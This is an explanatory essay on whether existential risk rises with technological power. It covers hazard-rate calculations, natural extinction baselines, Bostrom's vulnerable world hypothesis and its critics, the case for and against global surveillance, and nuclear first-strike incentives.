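# Technological Power and Existential Risk: Does Danger Rise with Capability?

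## What it means for risk to rise with power

Existential risk is the probability, over a stated period, that humanity goes extinct or suffers an equally complete and permanent loss of its prospects. Either event is called an existential catastrophe. For most of human history the plausible causes were natural, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Nuclear weapons added a possible human-made cause in 1945, and many researchers now consider the risks from engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comparable or greater. These human-made dangers come from the same growth in knowledge and wealth that produced vaccines and food surpluses. People have long asked whether that growth makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely on balance, and those who have thought hard about it disagree.

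Some of the disagreement is about what "risk" means. It can mean the chance of a terrible disaster or of one from which humanity never recovers, and either can be measured as the chance in a given year or the chance that it ever happens.

### Catastrophe, capability and risk

Humanity may recover from a global catastrophe, which kills a large share of people or wrecks the world economy, but it cannot recover from an existential catastrophe. To illustrate the difference, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), quotes Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, since survivors of the first could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another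 billion years.

The distinction between extinction and a catastrophe with survivors matters even if one rejects Parfit's ranking, because the two have different probabilities. Extinction is hard to bring about. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and outrun our ability to learn and respond. Bostrom notes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu hardly register on a graph of world population. Evidence that technology makes disasters bigger is therefore not enough to show that it makes them more likely to end in extinction.

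Besides extinction, Bostrom's classification of existential risks includes permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilization that has gone irreparably wrong, and a good one that later falls into ruin. A world tyranny would plausibly count if nobody could ever overthrow it, but not if it collapsed after two centuries. Such outcomes are harder to quantify, partly because calling a future "ruined" requires a value judgement, and most calculations in this field deal only with extinction.

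Capability is what a technology, or a person or AI system using it, can do. The risk from that capability depends on who has it, what they want, and what stands in their way. Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb, which needs weapons-grade fissile material that is rare and expensive to make. If common materials had been enough, the world would have been much more dangerous, even though each bomb would have been no more destructive.

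The same goes for whole societies. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) treats the state of technology at any moment as a bundle of capabilities, which might include a widespread ability to engineer pathogens as well as the ability to detect new diseases, develop vaccines and impose quarantines. Whether the next advance adds danger depends on the balance of the whole bundle.

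### The hazard rate and the chance of survival

Stating exactly how risk changes with power requires the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write this rate as δ and, in their simplest model, let it depend only on the level of technology, A. In that notation, risk rises with power if δ(A) increases with A.

The chance of surviving from now until time t is then

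S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds).

The formula comes from dividing the future into very short intervals. The chance of getting through each interval without catastrophe is one minus a tiny hazard, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of those factors. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches the exponential of minus the summed hazards. That sum, taken over all future time, is the cumulative risk. It is the area under the hazard curve, not a probability, so it can be larger than one. The chance of ever suffering the catastrophe is one minus exp(−cumulative risk).

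Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of surviving a century is then exp(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. The chance falls to exp(−1), or about 37 per cent, over a millennium, and to about 1 in 22,000 over ten thousand years. It falls because the risk accumulates, even though every year is equally dangerous.

Now suppose the rate starts at the same 0.1 per cent but halves every century. Cumulative risk comes to about 0.14, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe at all is about 87 per cent. The fall does have to be fast enough. If the rate shrinks only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, the area under the curve still grows without limit, though very slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the condition this way: indefinite survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite, which means, roughly, that the world must be on course to grow ever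 safer. (They set natural hazards aside here.)

David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) calculates risk century by century. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, r has to be below about two in a million. Thorstad objects that people describe a reduction in cumulative risk as tiny when it would require an enormous reduction in the risk of each century, most of which nobody alive can influence. Whether or not his ethical argument succeeds, a figure for risk means little without its period. A risk of 1 per cent a century is mild by the standards of this debate, but a risk of 1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century.

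Two people can therefore disagree about whether "risk is rising" and both be right, because the hazard rate may fall each year while the cumulative probability of catastrophe keeps rising.

State risk lasts as long as a technology or condition exists, as with standing nuclear arsenals, and accumulates over that time. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing a technology, whether or not the technology is dangerous afterwards, and generally does not depend on how long the change takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom and gives asteroids as a typical state risk and AI as perhaps the clearest transition risk. A graph of the hazard rate would show a long plateau for an arsenal and a narrow spike for the dangerous introduction of a new technology.

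### The natural baseline

Before the twentieth century, nearly all the hazards that might have ended the human species were natural, and our long survival limits how great the risk from them can have been. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated this limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt), and asked which rates would make humanity's survival so far too improbable to believe.

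*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be one in a million, so higher rates are almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so rates above that are merely unlikely. Applying the one-in-ten test to the two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo* lowers the ceiling to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

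That last figure is the most striking but the least secure, because it uses the weaker test and because a genus is harder to kill off than a species. *Homo* survived those two million years although several of its species died out. The highest fossil-based estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or roughly 1 in 560,000 a year, which is a little above the tight ceiling and far below the loose one.

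The estimates may also be biased, because only a species whose ancestors survived can make them, however high the risk was. In the simplest model by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, where the capacity for science arises by chance at a constant rate, this bias changes the ceilings by less than a factor of two. This is because, under a high extinction rate, the species that develop science are the ones that do so quickly, so their histories are short, whereas humanity's is long. The bias becomes serious only if science could almost never develop early, which they consider implausible. Geology gives some independent support for the ceilings, since asteroids at least five kilometres across strike Earth about once every six million years, and the flood basalt eruptions linked to mass extinctions occur about once every twenty to thirty million years.

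There is no comparable record for human-made dangers. Applied to the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, the same one-in-ten test excludes only hazard rates above about 2.8 per cent a year. With a steady hazard of 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving to 2026 would have been 44 per cent.

The baseline suggests that most present risk comes from human power, mainly because the natural ceiling is so low that a modest human-made hazard exceeds it. One chance in 100,000 a year would be more than eight times the tight ceiling. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, that year's risk was more than four times their loosest ceiling and more than 250 times their tightest. Kennedy's odds were only his impression of the crisis, and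 the one-in-a-thousand figure is a supposition, but even if the resulting estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still have been above the tight ceiling. If present extinction risk is more than minute, most of it must come from human activity, but the baseline does not show that the risk is more than minute.

Even natural hazards can become partly human-made. Modern travel, for example, might carry a new disease to populations it would once never have reached. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would have to have multiplied the natural risk by between 14 and 870 for such a disease to pose a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of extinction.

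None of this shows that risk must go on rising. Comparing a long period of low hazard with a short, recent one whose hazard may be higher can suggest that risk has increased, but not that it will keep increasing. Someone who takes up motorcycling raises their chance of an early death, but each further year of riding need not be more dangerous than the last, because they may become more skilled, buy a better helmet, or stop riding.

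### From Russell to the AI debate

The question dates back to the atomic bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell spoke about it in the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, as recorded in Hansard (1945), the official record of the British Parliament. Thirteen days earlier, the American, British and Canadian leaders had declared that there could be no adequate military defence against the new weapons (Hansard, 1945). Russell expected the bomb to become much more destructive and much cheaper, and he thought a far more violent weapon based on hydrogen would follow. He then asked the general question: "Is it possible for a scientific society to continue to exist", or must it destroy itself?

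Russell thought growing power would lead to ruin only if politics stayed as it was. If great wars did not stop, they would destroy civilized mankind, leaving "mere remnants" in outlying districts who were too unscientific to build atomic weapons. He had no faith in paper prohibitions, because in a serious war the penalty would be greater for obeying one than for breaking it. He hoped instead for an international body that alone possessed atomic energy and was strong enough to fight a great power. He thought such a body would sustain itself once it existed.

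Half a century later, the astronomer Carl Sagan gave the idea its best-known form in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined the same story on many worlds. Intelligence evolves, discovers the laws of nature, and finds that this knowledge can save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through what he called the time of perils, while others perish. Sagan also saw it as a coincidence that the same technology first lets a species wipe itself out and travel to other planets.

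The phrase has since become the name of a hypothesis, which Thorstad defines in *High risk, low reward* as the view that existential risk will stay high for several centuries but drop to a low level if humanity survives them. The hypothesis claims both that risk is high now and that it will later be low, and evidence for the first claim does not support the second.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, brought Sagan's question back into the argument over AI in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilization how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Near the end, Amodei returns to Sagan's many worlds and describes thinking machines as the last and hardest test, after industrialization and nuclear weapons.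 He thinks the odds of passing it are good. He also rejects the claim, argued from first principles, that AI systems will inevitably, or even probably, turn on humanity.

The debate had intensified by September. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Days later, Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced work. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which is also a fear about growing power, but not mainly about extinction.

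### Four answers

How does the hazard rate move as technology advances? Writers on the subject give four broad answers.

On the bleakest reading, risk keeps rising with power. In one such model, by the economist Charles Jones, technological development is an endless series of experiments, each with some chance of ending everything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare it to Russian roulette. Russell's view fits this reading for as long as great wars remain possible. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis also fits, with a similar condition about how the world is governed. It holds that continued technological development will reach capabilities that devastate civilization by default. If the hazard rate never heads towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen.

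In Sagan's view, risk rises and then falls. The philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, also thinks the danger could be temporary. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in *Duration of the time of perils*, expects the rate of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He expects cheap detection and sterilization to end the threat from disease, and small local supply chains to make industry easier to rebuild. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use economics to reach a similar path, which they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution, which first grows with an economy and then shrinks as people become rich enough to pay for clean air. Thorstad doubts that anyone has yet given good reason to expect risk to fall.

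Others think that people become safer, more or less steadily, as their power grows. The physicist David Deutsch comes close to this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which treats knowledge, and the wealth that comes with it, as the main protection against disasters of every sort, including unforeseen ones. An optimist of this kind can grant that some inventions are dangerous and still hold that a society which knows more will, on the whole, be better at dealing with them.

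The remaining answer is that risk and power have no fixed relation. One of Bostrom's diagrams fits this view well. It plots technology, coordination and insight on three axes, with dangerous regions between humanity's present position and safety. More of any one of them does not always help. A technology that arrives before the means to govern it might destroy a civilization that could have handled it a century later. Two societies with identical technology could then face quite different hazard rates, so knowing a society's power would not be enough to tell how much danger it was in.

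## The argument that some invention will ruin civilization by default

The best-known argument that danger will keep growing with power comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, a discovery or a technology. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck because he sees no sign that anyone has been choosing the balls with much care.

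"We can invent but we cannot un-invent," he writes. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, someone will eventually pull it out.

### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal, instead of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

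Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but persuading other physicists to stop publishing would have meant telling them why, which would have spread the idea. A government ban on nuclear physics would have left many dismissed physicists guessing at the reason. Confiscating glass and batteries might have won public support after a few cities had been destroyed. In the optimistic version of the story, governments keep order through informers, police raids and summary executions, while in the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. Even then, people who relearned how to make glass and electricity could rediscover the bomb.

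The thought experiment is less fanciful than it sounds. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as wholesale electricity. The difficulty of getting fissile material, not the cost of energy, protects cities from amateur bomb-makers, and nobody planned that difficulty.

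### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain a set of capabilities that makes "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

That condition is roughly the present one, and it has three features:

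- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely for money, power or convenience, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

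Bostrom calls these last few the apocalyptic residual. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, and they survive because most murderers kill very few people. The same failure rate would be intolerable if each murderer could destroy a city.

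"Devastation" here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. Today, 15 per cent of the world's people is about 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than double the toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by at most 15 per cent and mostly recovered within a few years.

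Such an event would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. Bostrom sets the threshold there because he wants to know when drastic remedies would be reasonable, and people might accept a good deal of surveillance to prevent something well short of extinction. He also defines a stronger version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but most of his argument concerns the weaker one, which could be true even if the risk of extinction from technology stayed small.

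### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom uses "easy nukes" as an example of destructive power that too many people could obtain. How easy an attack must be to threaten civilization depends on how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, one success would be enough, and he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

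In the "safe first strike" case, only a few powerful states can cause mass destruction, but technology gives them a reason to do it. During the Cold War, each superpower could expect to be able to retaliate after an attack, partly because nuclear-armed submarines were so hard to find. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, warheads were so fragile that one explosion could wreck others some distance away, and launches were very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have suffered fairly little damage, and the other would have been destroyed. Two governments with no particular wish for war might still have started one, because each feared that the other would strike first.

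In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide as it really is, so the world is heading for 15 or 20 °C of warming instead of about 3. Billions of people driving, farming and burning fuel for ordinary reasons would together ruin civilization, though no single actor could do much harm. Bostrom also imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt enough people.

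In the last case, "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment accidentally sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Tegmark and Bostrom recount in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that similar fears about a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, led to a detailed technical report. The report also covered runaway black holes and a collapse of the vacuum itself, which would spread at the speed of light. Analysts put the chance of such outcomes at practically nothing. But Tegmark and Bostrom warn that Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of this, because even if vacuum decay typically sterilized a region of space every 10,000 years, survivors in a lucky region would see nothing unusual.

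That leaves the calculations, which can be wrong. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but the other contributed even more. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

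The result was almost twice the top of the predicted range because the range covered only the uncertainties that the scientists had thought of. The same problem affects any calculation that an experiment is safe. Suppose the calculated chance of disaster is one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster in those mistaken cases is even one in ten thousand, the true risk is about a hundred times the calculated risk.

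We cannot infer from Castle Bravo how often safety calculations fail, though. It was a single error about the size of an expected explosion, whereas Teller asked whether a reaction could happen at all. Better physics would not have removed every danger either. If the atmospheric calculation had shown a 1 per cent chance of ignition, the leaders of the bomb project might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb. Bostrom would count that as a failure of incentives, much like the safe first strike, rather than bad luck.

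### How much the argument proves

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. That seems right, but the conclusion is modest. His four cases show that civilization could be vulnerable in several quite different ways, but they don't establish how likely any of them is. Three describe a world in which the facts are worse than in ours, and the fourth describes an accident that physicists consider extremely improbable.

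Nielsen argues that a cheap and simple way to destroy the world could exist even if nature has never stumbled on it, because random events explore only a minute share of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand the physics can search deliberately. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there and would seem impossible until the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to start a fire, which might then spread across the whole surface. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly, and an imaginary planet is not evidence about Earth, but the example shows how a vulnerable world could look safe for a very long time.

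He also points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns all the technologies people might ever develop. He proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even under the present world order. The actual probability could fall between the two. A 20 per cent chance of ruin, for instance, would be neither near-certain nor extremely unlikely.

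### Does technology behave like an urn?

If every draw from the urn were independent, each would carry the same small chance of ruin. That constant hazard rate would eventually ruin civilization, even if black balls were very rare.

Real inventions, however, change one another's effects, and Bostrom acknowledges that the metaphor has important limits. He says vulnerabilities can open and close. The danger from easy nukes, for example, would end if people found an affordable way to stop the explosions doing unacceptable damage. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour and tying some together with elastic, so that pulling one out drags others along. His example of the safe first strike also requires balls to change colour after they are drawn, because a better way of tracking submarines would look fairly harmless by itself but would turn an existing nuclear arsenal from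 grey to black.

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok argues more optimistically that having more people invent things faster could make people safer. He supposes that the urn holds an antidote to every black ball, as cheap vaccines and good masks might be for engineered viruses. Faster invention could then shorten the wait for the antidote.

One reader objected that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while defenders may need protection everywhere and all the time. Tabarrok replied that a proper antidote is, by definition, cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when the two arrive together. This definition answers the objection, but it makes it harder to believe that every black ball has an antidote. Bostrom thinks there may be no such protection against nuclear weapons.

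We should probably give up the urn metaphor. Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Nielsen looks at the whole collection of technologies, and he includes the laws and institutions around them. Fire is much less of a threat to a city that has fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. On this view, the question is whether humanity will pass through some collection in which catastrophe is almost inevitable. The formal hypothesis doesn't depend on the metaphor, because it is stated in terms of a set of capabilities. But it no longer follows that one terrible future invention must ruin us, because much depends on what else we have invented by then.

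### Is destruction getting easier?

If the world were drifting towards easy nukes, one might expect small groups to do more and more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or the other usual examples. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, though, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

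This is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, at least up to 2018. It is weaker evidence about the hypothesis itself, because a black ball could arrive with no gradual build-up, as easy nukes would have in 1933. It also doesn't bear on the safe first strike, which involves no small groups.

Hanson also worries more broadly about reasoning from extreme cases, because it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more government would prevent against an equally unlikely one that more government would cause. He suspects that existing institutions handle such scenarios especially badly, and cites the response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology as an example.

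### Ruin without a black ball

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that civilization could collapse even if no single invention would ruin it by default. The collapse could come from the accumulation of technologies that are beneficial or have mixed effects, because each new system depends on others.

Take a system that needs all of its N components to work. If component i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the rest, the chance that the whole system fails is

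1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

If each component independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10 per cent with ten components and 63 per cent with a hundred.

A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and software on distant servers, and a fault in any of these can hit thousands of farms at once. Companies often do not know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami shut down a factory in Japan, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint had been buying pigment from it.

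Manheim thinks ordinary incentives make this worse. A firm cannot lose more than its own existence, so it spends less on resilience than its failure would cost everyone else. Moderate spending may even backfire, because failures become rare but not impossible, and people keep building on weaknesses that an earlier failure would have exposed. He proposes that if technology develops indefinitely, a shock big enough to cause complete collapse will become almost certain.

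For that to happen, efficiency must keep taking priority over robustness in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, and the weaknesses must stay hard to spot. People must also have no simpler methods to go back to, and failures must either spread or happen at the same time. Manheim presents these as assumptions and accepts that the hypothesis would fail if some of them proved false.

They are all open to doubt. The formula above applies when every component is essential, but the risk is much lower when one component can replace another. Two independent suppliers that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing will both fail only one time in 10,000. Manheim himself notes that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be. Car makers also survived the loss of their pigment. A failure would have to be enormously larger to end civilization, and larger still to end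 the species.

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) have also taken up this general approach in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, drawing on the study of complex adaptive systems and tipping points. If fragility is the main danger, policy cannot rely on arresting people, because nobody intends the collapse. Manheim would instead put more research money into technologies that make systems resilient.

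### Four ways to stabilize the world

Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed. The danger depends on technology continuing to develop and on the world staying semi-anarchic, and people could change either condition. Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, and making both the policing of individuals and global governance far more effective. He expects little from the first two.

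Restricting technology in general would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, which is hardly realistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition. He does support differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage work on using lasers to enrich uranium and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This can delay the danger, but it is not a lasting solution if destruction turns out to be easier than protection even when technology is fully mature.

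Changing motives looks even less effective against easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut that kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the new technology would be. It might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to all eight billion. That range covers nearly four tenfold steps, and he treats each step as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers offsets only a twofold difference in destructive power, or about 0.3 of a step, so it would prevent devastation in roughly 8 per cent of cases. Motives matter more when only a few states have the dangerous capability. For example, a safe first strike would be much less worrying between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

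Bostrom's answer to easy nukes is policing. To show how far it might have to go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calls the device a "freedom tag" and says in a note that the Orwellian name is deliberate. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

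Domestic surveillance does not stop a government from launching a first strike, and may even help it wage war. Preventing a first strike calls for an authority that can make states keep their agreements, as does dealing with worse global warming. Some dangers would require both surveillance and such an authority. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone at risk.

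Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball appears may leave no time to respond. Governments would need many years to build a reliable surveillance system, but they might have only a few hours' warning if somebody posted instructions online. International agreement can take even longer. After decades of living with a nuclear threat that both sides acknowledged, the superpowers had achieved only limited disarmament.

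### The risk of permanent tyranny

Bostrom himself says that a government that could prevent every act of mass murder could probably prevent every rebellion too. Surveillance could protect despots, and a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad enough ideology took hold there, the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that better surveillance could catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup, but that a world government with no rivals, and with AI to help entrench it, might keep its constitution for an extremely long time. If that government was bad, the remedy could itself become an existential catastrophe.

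Tabarrok thinks a global surveillance state would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent, even for someone who cares only about existential risk. To keep its power, the state would have to crush dissent, and it would be tempted to block any invention that might create rivals. It would want powerful AI and perhaps nuclear weapons for itself. He also points out that many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that states inflicted on their own people.

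His historical evidence shows that states with great power often abuse it, but not that they keep it forever. But past tyrannies had foreign rivals, and a world government would have none. Heavy surveillance might also embitter people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom replies that he never claimed the remedies would be desirable all things considered. The hypothesis gives one reason to favour them, whose strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is, and he leaves the overall balance open. He states flatly in his opening summary that a general defence against inventions like easy nukes would require ubiquitous worldwide surveillance. Some readers think his reply is too cautious to match this, but this is a claim about what would work, and one can accept it while thinking the drawbacks too great. He also suggests ways to reduce the drawbacks. For example, several independent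 bodies might have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials might see only the information they needed. If people built a system carefully in calm times, they might also avoid building a much worse one in a panic.

The two dangers are hard to weigh against each other because Bostrom's threshold for devastation is far below existential catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of an invention like easy nukes that would devastate civilization, that humanity would fail to recover from one such devastation in twenty, and that global surveillance would prevent four out of five such devastations. Surveillance would then reduce existential risk by 0.4 percentage points. If it raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by more than that, it would increase existential risk overall, even though it might save more than a billion lives.

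Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighs the costs and benefits of worldwide real-time surveillance and concludes that it is not a good idea as things stand. Nielsen would like to find out whether people could design a system that detects catastrophic threats and comes with very strong guarantees of liberty, but he has no design yet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable.

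Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. For example, laboratories could order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of buying machines to make it, and staff at some laboratories could undergo background checks. These measures would not require anyone to wear a camera, but they would protect against only some of the dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

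## Nuclear weapons and the incentives of states

In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, the bombs are much the same as in the real Cold War, but the submarines are easier to find. The history of nuclear weapons also shows that danger doesn't simply rise with destructive power.

The total yield of the American nuclear arsenal grew by a factor of about half a million between 1945 and 1960. The US Department of Energy (1993) lists two warheads in 1945, with a combined yield of 0.04 megatons, and 18,638 warheads in 1960, with a combined yield of 20,491 megatons. One megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded.

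The American total nearly halved in 1961, to 10,948 megatons, even though the number of warheads rose to 22,229. It went on falling steadily from the mid-1960s, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997). One reason was accuracy. The threat that a warhead poses to a hardened target, such as a missile silo, is roughly proportional to

Y^(2/3) / CEP²,

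where Y is the yield and CEP is the radius within which half the warheads land. Halving the typical miss is therefore worth as much as making the bomb eight times as powerful. A country could give up megatons and still become better at destroying its opponent's missiles, which is the more worrying ability in a crisis.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. Most of the cuts since then came in the 1990s (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025). The latest count is 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for military use rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745. Russia has about 4,400 of these, the United States 3,700, China 620, and the other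 six nuclear-armed states about 1,025 in total. China's arsenal is growing, and US officials expect it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

The fall in the number of nuclear weapons since 1986 has surely reduced the damage that the largest possible war could do. It is much weaker evidence that war has become less likely, because the chance of war depends on what leaders think they would gain or lose by firing first.

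### Why firing first can look safer than waiting

Suppose a leader fears that an enemy is about to attack. Let S be the loss from being struck first, and F the loss from striking first and then suffering whatever retaliation the enemy can still manage. If the leader puts the probability of an attack at p, and counts only these losses, firing first looks better when F < pS, or

p > F/S.

If a surprise attack would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, retaliation might do only a fifth as much harm as an enemy first strike. A state would then reduce its expected losses by attacking first if it put the chance of an enemy attack above 20 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. But if retaliation would be as terrible as the original attack, neither side gains by striking first, however likely an attack seems. This is why it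 matters so much whether weapons can survive an attack. Leaders also have other reasons for restraint, including horror at the act itself.

Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, make the problem worse. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker would need 200 missiles to disarm the other side and has only 100. If every missile carries ten, 20 missiles are enough, and the attacker keeps 80. Kristensen and Korda describe how this puts pressure on leaders to launch in a crisis before they lose their best weapons. Russia and the United States have long cited the risk of losing missiles to a first strike as their reason for keeping them on high alert.

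From 1960 the United States kept nuclear missiles on submarines, where the Soviet Union could not reliably find them, and the Soviet Union later did the same. A force that can survive a first strike and retaliate is called a secure second-strike force. Many strategists think these forces made the Cold War safer by removing the reward for a surprise attack. If so, a further advance in military technology lowered the risk of war without making any bomb less destructive, which is hard to reconcile with the view that risk always rises with power.

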